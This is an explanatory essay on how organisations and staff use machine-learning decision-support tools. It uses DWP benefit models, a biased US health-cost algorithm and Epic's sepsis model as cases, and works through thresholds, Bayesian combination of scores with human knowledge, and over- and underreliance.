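# How people and organisations use machine-learning decision support, and what to study before deploying it

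## What decision support is and where human behaviour enters

Algorithmic decision support is software that uses data to give a human decision-maker a prediction (an estimate of how likely something is) or a recommendation (advice on what to do about it). Courts use it to estimate how likely a defendant is to fail to appear for trial, hospitals use it to identify patients who may have sepsis, and benefit offices use it to choose which claims to check. Earlier systems applied rules that their builders had drawn from experts, while most newer ones use machine learning to derive rules from past cases. In both kinds of system a person still makes the decision, whereas in full automation the output triggers the action directly.

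Organisations pay for decision-support systems because they expect better or cheaper decisions. Joachim Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, argued that organisations tend to overlook how many human choices surround the software. People decide to build it, build it, and read its output, with the same biases and limits that the software was meant to remove.

### From past records to an outcome

A developer starts with a file of past cases with known outcomes. Each case has features X, such as a student's grades, and an outcome Y, such as whether the student graduated. A fitting procedure searches for the formula whose predictions come closest, on average, to the recorded outcomes. For a new case, the formula gives a score, R(X) = E[Y | X], which is the expected average outcome among cases with the same features. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues,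 2025) describes a tool of this kind in Wisconsin's public schools. Its developers refit it every year on an earlier cohort. It gives each student a score between 0 and 1 for the chance of graduating on time, and a risk category of low, moderate or high.

Sometimes the recorded outcome is a person's judgement. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a tool to find urgent messages from people on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. *Urgent Journal Messages*, DWP's official record of the tool, says the training data contained 53,635 urgent messages and about 5.4 million others, labelled using flags that support agents had set by hand under the previous process. The model is a logistic regression, which calculates a probability from weighted features, and it outputs a yes-or-no flag. In 2024 its precision was 15.3%, meaning that about 85 of every 100 flagged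 messages were not urgent. Its recall was 79.7%, so it failed to flag roughly one in five urgent messages. Low precision is normal when the target is rare. But because the labels came from agents' flags, the model had no chance to learn to find the kinds of urgent message that agents missed.

Somebody has to choose the threshold that turns a model's score into a recommendation. Suppose that checking a claim costs an office £50 in staff time and that catching a wrong one saves £400. A claim with probability p of being wrong is then worth checking when p × £400 exceeds £50, or when p is above 12.5%. Medical researchers derived a similar rule for treatment decisions in 1975, but according to *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025), people who set thresholds in practice have generally not based them on it. A threshold of 50% makes sense if the two possible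 mistakes do equal harm and the model is correctly specified. In the example above, it would leave many claims unchecked that are worth checking.

*Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a prediction can change an outcome only by changing a decision. Telling an official that the risk is 80% makes a difference only if the official then acts differently and the action works. A school may know exactly which students will drop out and still have no advising programme that keeps them enrolled. The organisation also sets the conditions under which staff use the score, for example by requiring judges to record their reasons when they depart from a recommendation.

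A second DWP tool shows the whole chain, from risk score to staff decision to money saved. It screens requests for advances, which are repayable sums for new Universal Credit claimants awaiting their first payment. According to the legal magazine Counsel, the developers trained the model on past fraudulent requests, and it gives each new request a risk score and refers those above a threshold to staff. Staff then review all the available information and approve or decline the request, according to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an assessment of the tool's fairness. DWP compares staff decisions on flagged requests with their decisions on a random control sample, and reports that the model is about three times more effective at finding fraud risk. But Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that staff rejected only around 7,000 flagged requests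 over three years, which directly saved less than £5 million. The department credits its other controls with preventing far more.

The threefold figure also depends on human judgement at both ends. If staff know which requests the model has flagged and lean towards rejecting them, the comparison will overstate how good the model is.

### The ideal decision-maker and the appeal of software

Economists have long reasoned about an idealised person, *homo economicus*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes this agent as having complete information about the options, perfect foresight of their consequences, and the ability to work out which option serves the agent best. When consequences are uncertain, the agent multiplies the value u of each possible consequence by its probability p, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest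 total, Σ p × u.

The normative benchmark for decision support is the decision that a perfectly rational user with correct beliefs and clear goals would make from the same file and the same score. This user, unlike an all-knowing agent, has no foresight. Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for combining the file and the score. Researchers can measure real decisions against this benchmark without assuming that people meet it. In the 1950s Herbert Simon proposed replacing the all-knowing agent with one that has only the information and computing power of an actual organism, an idea he named bounded rationality. The statistician Leonard Savage noted that, under the strict theory, someone who must bet on a remote digit of π ought to compute it, even if the computing costs more than the prize. Similarly, a caseworker who skips one of many files may be making a mistake, or may be sensibly saving time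 for other work.

Respectable evidence supports the hope that software will do better than people. Camerer (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics*, recounts how the psychologist Paul Meehl gathered the 22 studies he could find in 1954 that compared clinicians' predictions with simple statistical formulas. In every study, the formula matched or beat the average clinician. A later review of 117 studies found only six in which the clinicians did better. People were good at noticing what mattered in a case but poor at combining it consistently. Kahneman (2019), in a comment on Camerer's chapter, attributed most human error to noise, meaning that the same person gives different answers when shown the same case twice. A formula fitted to a clinician's own past judgements predicts outcomes better than the clinician does, simply because it is consistent. He advised replacing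 people with algorithms "whenever possible".

Organisations have their own reasons for adopting decision support. Ulrich Meyer and Werner (2024), in *Making Choices Rational*, trace the attraction to an ideal organisations already hold, of decision-making as rational calculation of consequences, which AI systems appear to fulfil. Money is another reason. In 2025-26, DWP overpaid an estimated £9.7 billion, or 6.0% of benefit spending outside the State Pension, according to the *Report on Accounts* (2026) by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. Fraud accounted for £6.8 billion of that, and officials' errors for £1.0 billion. A benefits office may therefore want a tool more to direct its staff's attention than to correct their biases.

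There is also a case for keeping people involved. Camerer cites a 1990 study of managers forecasting product sales and coupon use. The part of their forecasts that a statistical model could not reproduce still correlated at about 0.30 with actual outcomes, and averaging the managers' forecasts with the model's improved on the model alone, so the managers evidently knew something the model did not capture. But a researcher did the averaging in that study, and Meehl's comparisons set a person against a formula. Neither design can show what happens when a person receives the formula's output and can choose to follow or ignore it.

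### Meyer's three groups of decisions

Meyer sorts the human choices around a system into three groups: which decisions to use it for, how to produce its output, and how to use the results. The groups overlap because an organisation considering a tool already has some use for it in mind, and the quality of the output affects how people can sensibly use it.

Meyer approaches the question of whether to adopt decision support with four rules from engineering for dividing work between people and machines. The law may decide, as when European data protection rules limit fully automated decisions about important aspects of a person's life. Otherwise, an organisation can give the task to whichever performs it better, compare costs and benefits, or consider what the people involved will accept. These rules can conflict. An algorithm can process thousands of credit applications an hour, while a careful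 human needs several minutes for one, so requiring human review slows the work.

Analysts building the system choose its data, time period, method and display, and never write down many of these choices. The third group of choices begins when the system produces its output. Staff first decide whether to consult it. Meyer cites a review of clinical decision support in which practitioners used the system, on average, 34.2% of the times they could have. Staff who consult the output must then decide how much weight to give it against everything else they know. Meyer points out that a person with no other information has nothing to contribute, and that a person who weighs the output and their own information badly can do worse than either the software alone or an unaided human.

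A decision-support tool's value to an organisation depends on how much it improves decisions and how much that improvement is worth. The statistics that developers report, such as precision and recall, do not measure this value.

### One tool in two offices

An invented example makes the gap visible. An office receives 1,000 benefit claims, of which 100 are wrong. A tool flags 120 of them, and 80 of the flagged claims are wrong. A flag amounts to a recommendation to stop the payment, and no flag to a recommendation to pay. The tool has therefore caught 80 of the 100 errors, raised 40 false alarms, and left 20 errors among the 880 unflagged claims. (The error rate is not outlandish. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) records that 20% of the claims DWP examined in a targeted review were incorrect.)

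Two offices install this tool. In both, staff open every flagged file and judge it correctly. Staff in the first office also keep reading the unflagged files and find 10 of the 20 errors the tool missed. Staff in the second stop reading unflagged files and find none. For comparison, a third office has no tool, and its staff read every file and find half of the errors. In a fourth, staff accept every flag without reading the file.

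| How staff work | Wrong claims found | Correct claims stopped | Right decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool, read every file | 50 | 0 | 950 |
| Check flags, read the rest | 90 | 0 | 990 |
| Check flags, ignore the rest | 80 | 0 | 980 |
| Accept every flag, ignore the rest | 80 | 40 | 940 |

The tool is equally accurate in every office that has it, but the second office lets through twice as many errors as the first, and the office that accepts every flag does worse than the office with no tool.

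Overreliance means following a system's output more than its accuracy and the user's own information justify. Staff who accept every flag are overrelying, because reading the flagged files would have cleared 40 claimants. The office that ignores unflagged files is harder to judge. Its staff would have to read 88 files to find each further error, which would take 22 hours at 15 minutes per file. An ideal user would also skip those files if the typical error were a small overpayment, but the staff are overrelying if it leaves a family without rent.

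Underreliance is the opposite fault: giving the output less influence than its accuracy justifies, as when staff leave flagged files at the bottom of the pile. An override is any decision that departs from the recommendation, whether right or wrong. The first office made 50 overrides, all correct (40 cleared false alarms and 10 caught missed errors). A manager who treated a high override rate as disobedience would discourage the better-performing office.

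Researchers often measure reliance more simply, by counting how often people accept incorrect advice (overreliance) or reject correct advice (underreliance). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, gives these as the usual definitions. It separates both from trust, which is an attitude, since a person may distrust a system and still follow it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter definition that also records the person's initial judgement, and counts overreliance only when someone drops a correct judgement for wrong advice. When the person and the system agreed from the start, it is impossible to tell whether the person relied on the advice.

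Such counts are practical, but they depend on how each decision turned out. A caseworker who has no information besides a flag and follows it will be right two times in three. In the remaining third of cases she is counted as overreliant, though the ideal user would also have followed the flag.

Complementarity means that a person using the system decides better than either the person or the system alone. Both main offices in the example achieve it, with 990 and 980 right decisions against 950 for unaided staff and 940 for the tool alone. It is less common in experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experimental studies, mostly of older, non-generative systems, and found that combinations did on average 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two partners. Combining them brought gains when the humans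 were the stronger partner and losses when the AI was. The same team's update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers only generative AI and excludes simple predictive models like the benefit office's. It found a shortfall of 0.35 against the better partner and a gain of 0.53 over people working alone.

There are exceptions. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports that people working with a language model in an inventory-management experiment did about 10% better than the best alternative without collaboration. Complementarity is also a demanding test. Where the law requires a human decision, an organisation cannot use the software alone, so it may reasonably settle for its staff doing better with the software than without it.

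### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Raji and colleagues observe that different research communities study different parts of the chain, even for a single tool such as a pretrial risk score. Accuracy tests compare scores with outcomes and leave out the decision-maker, so they would rate every office in the invented example the same. In laboratory experiments, researchers show people scores and record their choices. Because the researchers control both the case and the advice, they can isolate why someone follows or resists the advice. However, the participants seldom have a backlog or a supervisor, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed included novices.

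A randomised trial inside a working organisation, which shows the score for some cases and withholds it for others, can establish whether the tool changed decisions and outcomes. It would detect that the second office finds fewer errors than the first, but would not by itself explain why. Administrative records cover far more cases over longer periods and show when staff override the tool, but they rarely show whether anyone opened an unflagged file. They also often lack the outcome that a different decision would have produced. When a defendant is detained, for example, nobody learns whether that person would have come to court.

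Observation and interviews can fill in part of what the records omit. A researcher sitting in the second office would soon notice that staff had stopped reading, and could ask whether a quota or a manager's instruction had caused it, though one office is weak evidence of how common the habit is. Official inquiries and court cases can compel documents and testimony that no researcher would obtain. They usually begin after serious harm, so they help explain how a failure unfolded but provide almost no information about how often such systems fail.

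## Evidence on the choices made while a system is selected and built

Meyer notes that analysts often choose a tool's data and methods without working out how each choice affects the result. A finished tool reflects only one set of choices, so studying that tool alone cannot show how much the choices matter. Researchers have therefore given the same data to many teams and compared their answers.

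### Many teams, one dataset

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Every team received the same records of 2,053 players from the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and of the 3,147 referees those players had met during their careers. Two people who did not know the research question had rated the players' skin tone from photographs. Each team chose its own method, received comments on it from other teams, and could revise it before submitting a final answer.

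The researchers compared the teams' answers as odds ratios, where 1 means that skin tone makes no difference. The median was 1.31, meaning that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for the darkest-skinned players than for the lightest-skinned. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not, so a client who hired one of them at random would have had almost a one-in-three chance of hearing that the data showed no clear effect.

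The full range of estimates overstates how much the teams disagreed. The two highest estimates had very wide margins of error, 24 of the 29 lay between 1.02 and 1.48, and no team found a significant effect in the opposite direction. The question was also ambiguous. It could refer to the raw difference between the two groups or to whether referees treat otherwise similar players differently, and each reading calls for different statistical adjustments. The teams adjusted for 21 different combinations of variables. Some adjusted for a player's club and league, although the file recorded these only as they were when the data were collected, and many players had received their cards elsewhere. A more precise question would probably have produced more similar answers.

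In a brain-imaging project that Meyer also cites, 70 teams analysed the same scans of 108 people performing a task about risky decisions, and answered nine yes-or-no questions about activity in particular brain regions, according to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*. Every team used a different sequence of processing steps, as *HCP Multi-Pipeline* notes, and the teams disagreed widely on most of the questions. But *Go Figure*, a paper on how neuroscientists present images, highlights the neglected finding that the statistical maps behind the answers were strongly correlated across a large group of teams. Much of the disagreement appeared only when teams applied a threshold to turn a continuous map into a yes or no. Developers also apply a threshold when they turn a risk score into a flag, so two tools with very similar scores can give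 different recommendations.

Both projects tested hypotheses, and neither produced a predictive tool. A developer can use a check that these teams lacked. She can set aside some past cases, fit several models to the rest, and see which model best predicts the reserved cases. This will expose a poor formula but not a poorly chosen outcome, because the reserved cases record the same outcome as the others.

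### Cost as a stand-in for medical need

Many large US health systems offer extra help to patients with complex health needs, and use commercial software to find them. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used tools. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint the paper in their course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

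The health systems wanted to know who needed more care, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Cost is a convenient substitute for need because sicker patients generally cost more. But Black patients had less access to treatment, so health systems spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. Suppose two patients have the same four chronic conditions, and one costs $10,000 a year while the other, who finds it harder to see a doctor, costs $7,000. A perfect forecast of cost would rank the second patient as less needy, and testing the forecast against recorded costs would not reveal the problem.

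At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. At the 97th percentile, where the software selected patients automatically, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. To get this figure, they swapped patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*.

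The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients. Together they built a version that predicted a combination of cost and health. One measure of the bias was how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than White patients with the same score. The new version reduced this number by 86% according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, and by 84% according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*.

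These calculations show which patients would have received a high score, but not whether they would have received help. For patients between the 55th and 96th percentiles, the software only suggested enrolment, and the decision depended partly on their doctor. A better score would have moved some sicker patients up into that band, but old records cannot show whether their doctors would have enrolled them.

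### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves survival. In 2018 Epic Systems, the leading US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that gave each hospital patient a frequently updated score from 0 to 100. The score was meant to warn staff before sepsis set in.

According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the sepsis model's developers counted every case billed as sepsis and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers who later tested the model, said it had in effect learned to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The labels for DWP's urgent-message tool had the same weakness, because they also came from what staff had noticed.

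Singh's team tested the model on 38,455 stays at Michigan's hospital. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen stay with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it. A coin flip would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Tech Brew (2021) wrote that the model was correct 63% of the time, which is a common misreading, since an AUC does not measure how many alerts are correct.

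At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis. Of the 843 it caught, only 183 involved patients whom clinicians had not already given timely antibiotics.

Epic replied that the study had left out the tuning a hospital should do before deployment. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic also said that Michigan's low threshold would be expected to produce more false alarms. The point about the threshold is true, but a higher threshold would have missed even more cases, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold. Michigan was not an isolated case. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled three studies and found an AUC of 0.65. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong. The two sides had defined sepsis and its onset differently.

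In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) then examined 77,582 stays at the same hospital and varied which of the model's predictions they counted.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Flagged stays that had sepsis | Sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
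| Only before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had begun treatment or ordered relevant tests before the patient met the criteria. The last row is the relevant one for a hospital that wants alerts about cases clinicians do not yet suspect, and there the model did no better than chance. That is a severe test, though, because a doctor who orders a blood culture may suspect sepsis without being sure, and could still benefit from an alert. The model also had less data at that stage, which may account for part of the fall in performance.

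Epic replaced the model in August 2022 and adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that work on the new version began in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, so the criticism did not prompt the work, though it may have influenced it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits across four US health systems, each of which had first tuned it to local data. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it performed better than the old version in all four systems.

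The new model still raised many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that developed within the next 12 hours. The test also counted only patients for whom clinicians had eventually ordered cultures and antibiotics, so it could not show whether the new model finds cases that clinicians miss altogether.

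Even the AUC of the new version depends on whether the model is judged once per hospital visit or on every prediction. The range was 0.82 to 0.92 per visit. When Wong and colleagues judged each prediction separately, by whether sepsis followed at any point in the stay, it was 0.72 to 0.83. Many researchers evaluate such models only per patient, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A buyer who sees only per-patient figures will expect the model to work better on the ward than staff are likely to find.

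### Defaults, expectations and effort already spent

Meyer suggests several psychological reasons why people make poor choices while building a system and fail to correct them. One is the tendency to keep the default option. This can be risky when choosing a threshold. To catch 60% of cases with the new Epic model, one of the four health systems needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37. If the first had used the second's threshold, it would have missed many more patients. Wong and colleagues also report that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, three years after its replacement came out. Inertia may explain this, but switching also takes staff time and local tuning, so some may have had good reasons to wait.

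Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour evidence that fits one's existing beliefs. An analyst who expects a certain result may keep adjusting the data and settings until it appears, then choose the chart that displays it best. The football study is a partial test of this, because the researchers asked the analysts in advance what they expected to find. These expectations did not readily explain the differences between their results. However, the analysts had no product to sell and knew that other teams would scrutinise their methods. A software company's developers, or a manager who has promised savings, may be under more pressure to find favourable results.

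Effort already spent adds to that pressure. People who have worked on a project for a long time usually want it to succeed, even though only future costs and benefits should decide whether it continues. A hospital that has signed a contract and trained its staff has a similar motive to interpret a disappointing pilot favourably. Meyer draws these arguments mainly from general research on decision-making, so the risks are plausible, but this research doesn't show how often each one spoils a real system.

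Some failures need no psychological explanation. Epic's developers tested their first model against their own definition of sepsis, and an impartial analyst using that definition would also have reported a flattering figure. Buyers can remedy this by testing the tool on their own cases, against the outcome they care about. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without doing so.

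### Accuracy and value to the organisation

An AUC summarises performance across every possible threshold, while an organisation uses one. *Transforming sepsis management* (2025), a review of AI tools for the condition, therefore asks developers to report how many cases a model catches, and how many of its alerts are right, at thresholds relevant to clinical practice. Those figures are more useful but still omit what staff already knew and what each mistake costs. A simple estimate of a tool's value would be:

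Value = (extra cases found × benefit per case) − (alerts × cost of answering one) − cost of buying and running the tool

The Michigan figures supply two of these quantities. The first Epic model flagged 6,971 stays and found 183 patients whose antibiotics were late, or one for every 38 flagged stays. If responding to each flag takes 15 minutes, staff work about nine and a half hours for each such patient. That time is well used if earlier treatment often saves a life, and wasted if doctors would have noticed the problem soon afterwards anyway. A hospital cannot tell which is true from the AUC of 0.63. A model with an AUC of 0.9 is of little use if it mostly flags patients who are already receiving treatment.

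Few researchers have gathered the missing numbers. Meyer cites a review that found 1,836 papers on computerised decision support in hospitals from 2010 to 2021, nine of which dealt with the cost of implementing it. In another review, covering 2010 to 2023, 29 of 3,113 potentially relevant articles dealt with economic consequences. Many of the remaining papers had other aims, so the proportions exaggerate the neglect, but a hospital manager preparing a budget still had only nine papers on implementation costs to draw on. The 2026 test of Epic's new model did not examine whether the model reduced deaths either.

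A model's value also depends on how staff respond to its alerts, which developers' choices can affect. The first Epic model sent so many alerts that some doctors ignored them and some hospitals switched it off, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* (2026). In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) describe this problem mathematically, using a judge who receives risk scores. In one of their models, the judge becomes less likely to follow a recommendation as the share of high-risk flags rises, and in another, as she sees more errors. If people behave like this, lowering the alert threshold would flag more true cases but make staff less likely to act on each flag.

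Raji and Liu assume these reactions based on earlier psychological research and simulate their consequences, so they do not show how strong the reactions are in practice. But a developer who reruns a better model on old records also assumes that staff would respond to its alerts as they did to the old ones. Alerts from Epic's second version are right roughly twice as often as those from the first, and the records cannot show whether nurses who ignored the first version's alerts would have ignored the second version's too.

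## How an ideal user would combine a prediction with other knowledge

To judge whether a nurse was right to ignore an alert, a researcher needs to know how much the alert should have changed her mind. The normative benchmark is an ideal user who starts with how common the condition is, adjusts that probability for each piece of evidence, and acts if the result is above a threshold. The threshold depends on how harmful a needless action would be compared with a missed case.

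### From prior odds to a decision

The arithmetic is simplest in odds, the ratio of patients with a disease to patients without it. If 2 patients in 10 have the disease, the probability is 20% and the odds are 2 to 8, or 0.25. Mandell's *Clinical Decision-Making Strategies*, a chapter of a medical manual, gives the conversions for a probability p: odds = p / (1 − p), and p = odds / (1 + odds).

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence in a patient who has the disease, divided by the probability of seeing it in a patient who does not. A symptom that occurs in 60% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones has a likelihood ratio of 3. Bayes' rule then takes this form:

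Posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If 10% of patients have the disease, the odds before any evidence comes in (the prior odds) are 1/9. A doctor who finds the symptom multiplies these odds by 3 to get the posterior odds, which are 1/3, or a probability of 25%.

A risk score is usually a probability, so the doctor has to convert it to a likelihood ratio before she can combine it with her own evidence. If the system alone gives the patient a 40% chance of having the disease, the odds are 2/3. Dividing by the prior odds of 1/9 gives a likelihood ratio of 6. This works only if the score is calibrated, meaning that 40% of the patients who receive it have the disease, and if the same prior applies to the doctor's patients. She can multiply her own ratio by the system's only if knowing one finding does not help to predict the other within each group of patients, those with the disease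 and those without it.

The threshold for treatment depends on B, the benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and R, the harm of treating someone who does not. If p is the probability of disease, treatment is worthwhile when p × B exceeds (1 − p) × R, so the threshold is p = R / (B + R). Mandell gives the example of a clot-dissolving drug for suspected heart attacks. If the drug saves 3 in 100 patients who are having a heart attack and kills 1 in 100 who are not, doctors should give it when the probability of a heart attack is above 1 / (3 + 1), or 25%. The benefit office's 12.5% threshold follows the same formula, where R is the £50 cost of a check and B is the £400 saved minus that cost, or £350.

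Two people with identical beliefs may reasonably use different thresholds. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) adds the patient's values to the formula, so a patient who minds a treatment's side effects twice as much has a threshold twice as high. A doctor who overrides a recommendation to treat at 60% may therefore have judged the probability correctly. Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn that the classic formula counts the same harm twice when doctors define a disease by the event that treatment should prevent, such as a new blood clot. Mandell adds that the inputs are often so uncertain that the method is hard to use outside well-studied conditions.

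### Why free information does not harm an ideal user on average

*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. A person loses 50 points for carrying one on a dry day, 100 for being without one in the rain, and none otherwise. If it rains on 30% of days, a person with no other information should leave the umbrella at home, because that loses 30 points a day on average and always carrying it loses 35.

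Now suppose that 40% of mornings are cloudy, and that rain follows 60% of cloudy mornings and 10% of clear ones. If she takes the umbrella only on cloudy mornings, she loses an average of 20 points on those days and 10 on clear days, or 14 overall. Looking at the sky therefore saves her an average of 16 points a day. It cannot make her worse off on average, because she could always ignore what she sees and leave the umbrella at home as before. But on 16% of days it does make her worse off, because she takes the umbrella and it doesn't rain.

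Leonard Savage and I. J. Good each proved this result in general form. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended Good's argument to uncertain evidence, and *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) did so for evidence expressed as likelihood ratios. The theorem assumes the information is free, so it ignores the time needed to open and read a score. It also calculates the average with the user's own probabilities, so someone who misunderstands how clouds relate to rain will still expect to gain from looking at the sky, but may in fact lose. Only a user with correct beliefs can count on doing at least as well in practice with the information as without it.

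Information is useful for a decision only if it could change that decision. Mandell advises doctors to order a test only if the result will affect what they do, and *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived a "testing" threshold from the same reasoning. Suppose the threshold for treatment is 50% and the strongest warning a system can give has an independent likelihood ratio of 6. A doctor who puts the probability below one in seven is not underrelying on the system if she skips its score, because even the strongest warning would leave her estimate below 50%.

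### One patient and two mistakes

The patient discussed earlier has a 10% prior probability of being ill. If treating a healthy person does as much harm as failing to treat an ill one, the doctor should treat when the probability of illness is above 50%. Her own finding has a likelihood ratio of 3, and the system's evidence has a ratio of 6. If the two are independent, the posterior odds are 1/9 × 3 × 6 = 2, which is a probability of 67%, so she should treat.

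But suppose she typed her finding into the patient's record and the system used it to calculate the score. The ratio of 6 then already includes her finding. The correct odds are 1/9 × 6 = 2/3, a probability of 40%, and she should not treat. The system's other information only doubles her odds, which raises the probability from 25% to 40%. If she overlooks this, she counts her finding twice, arrives at 67% and treats. Of 100 such patients, 40 have the disease, so treating them all produces 60 mistakes, compared with 40 from treating none. Without the system she would have stopped at 25% and correctly withheld treatment, so the score led her to a worse decision even though it was perfectly calibrated.

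Now suppose that the evidence is independent, but the doctor distrusts the system and counts only half of its log likelihood ratio. Halving the logarithm is the same as taking the square root of the ratio, so she uses about 2.45 instead of 6. She gets odds of 0.82, or a probability of 45%, and withholds treatment from a patient whose true probability is 67%. Among 100 such patients, withholding treatment produces 67 mistakes, compared with 33 if she treated them all. However, she would also have withheld treatment without the system, so she has missed a benefit but is no worse off.

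| Evidence | How the doctor combines it | Her estimate | Correct probability | Her decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Counts both in full | 67% | 67% | Treats, correctly |
| System's includes hers | Counts both in full | 67% | 40% | Treats, wrongly |
| Independent | Halves the system's | 45% | 67% | Withholds, wrongly |
| System's includes hers | Halves the system's | 45% | 40% | Withholds, correctly |

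In the last row, the two mistakes nearly cancel out, so training that doctor to trust the system fully would make her decision worse. If the threshold were 25%, as in the heart attack example, every estimate in the table would lead to treatment, and neither mistake would affect the patient.

Predictions from real systems may well overlap with what their users already know. The first Epic sepsis model did no better than chance once researchers excluded predictions made after any sign of treatment, so its high scores may partly have reflected what doctors already suspected. A doctor who ordered a blood culture and then saw the score rise could have taken the rise as independent evidence of sepsis, even though her own order may have caused it.

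### The two mistakes as equations

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, describe both mistakes with one equation, which they went on to estimate for professional radiologists:

Log posterior odds = b × log(likelihood ratio of the system's output) + d × log(odds from the user's own information)

An ideal user has b = d = 1 and uses the likelihood ratio of the system's output given what she already knows. Automation neglect means b is smaller than d, and automation bias means b is larger. The distrustful doctor has b = 0.5 and d = 1.

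A person who neglects correlation puts the wrong likelihood ratio into the equation. The doctor whose finding was already in the score used 6, the ratio for the system's output on its own, when she should have used 2, the ratio given her own finding. Agarwal and colleagues call the general form of this mistake signal dependence neglect.

They prove that a user whose only fault is automation neglect, with d = 1, cannot do worse with the system than without it. She adjusts her belief in the right direction but not far enough, so whenever she changes her decision, the ideal user would have changed it too. A user with automation bias can do worse with the system, because she may adjust her belief too far and cross the decision threshold when she should not.

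Ignoring the overlap can even move the doctor's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose her finding has a likelihood ratio of 8, and the system's prediction, which already takes that finding into account, has a likelihood ratio of only 6. The system's other evidence must have lowered the probability, so the ideal user would lower her estimate from 47% to 40%. A doctor who ignored the overlap would multiply 8 by 6 and raise her estimate to 84%.

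### What a system is worth to someone who already has information

These examples concern single patients. To judge a system as a whole, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define the value of information, v(S), as the amount by which an ideal user could reduce her expected loss by seeing S, compared with deciding without any information. If H is the person's own information and A is the system's, the marginal value of the system is:

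v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

The system's marginal value can be far larger or far smaller than v(A), its value on its own. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and a system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people, and their errors are independent. A flag from either one raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but flags from both raise it to 83.1%. If treatment requires a probability of at least 50%, neither is useful alone, because nobody would be treated. Among a million people, treating those flagged by both would mean treating 490 people who have the disease and about 100 who don't. That is 390 fewer mistakes than treating nobody, and the system's marginal value is this entire gain. But a system that reads the same X-ray as an expert may be highly accurate and still add almost nothing to what she already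 knows.

Researchers can also use this approach to find information that people are failing to use. Guo and colleagues calculated how much better an ideal user would do with people's recorded decisions and one further fact than with the decisions alone. They applied this method to an experiment in which people judged whether videos were fake. Of the seven video features, a flickering face was the one whose information unaided people missed most and the AI missed least. Showing people the AI's predictions closed only part of the gap.

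The marginal value is what an ideal user would gain. For squared error and some similar measures of loss, Amin and colleagues prove that a real user's gain is:

Gain from assistance = v(A | H) − behavioural penalty

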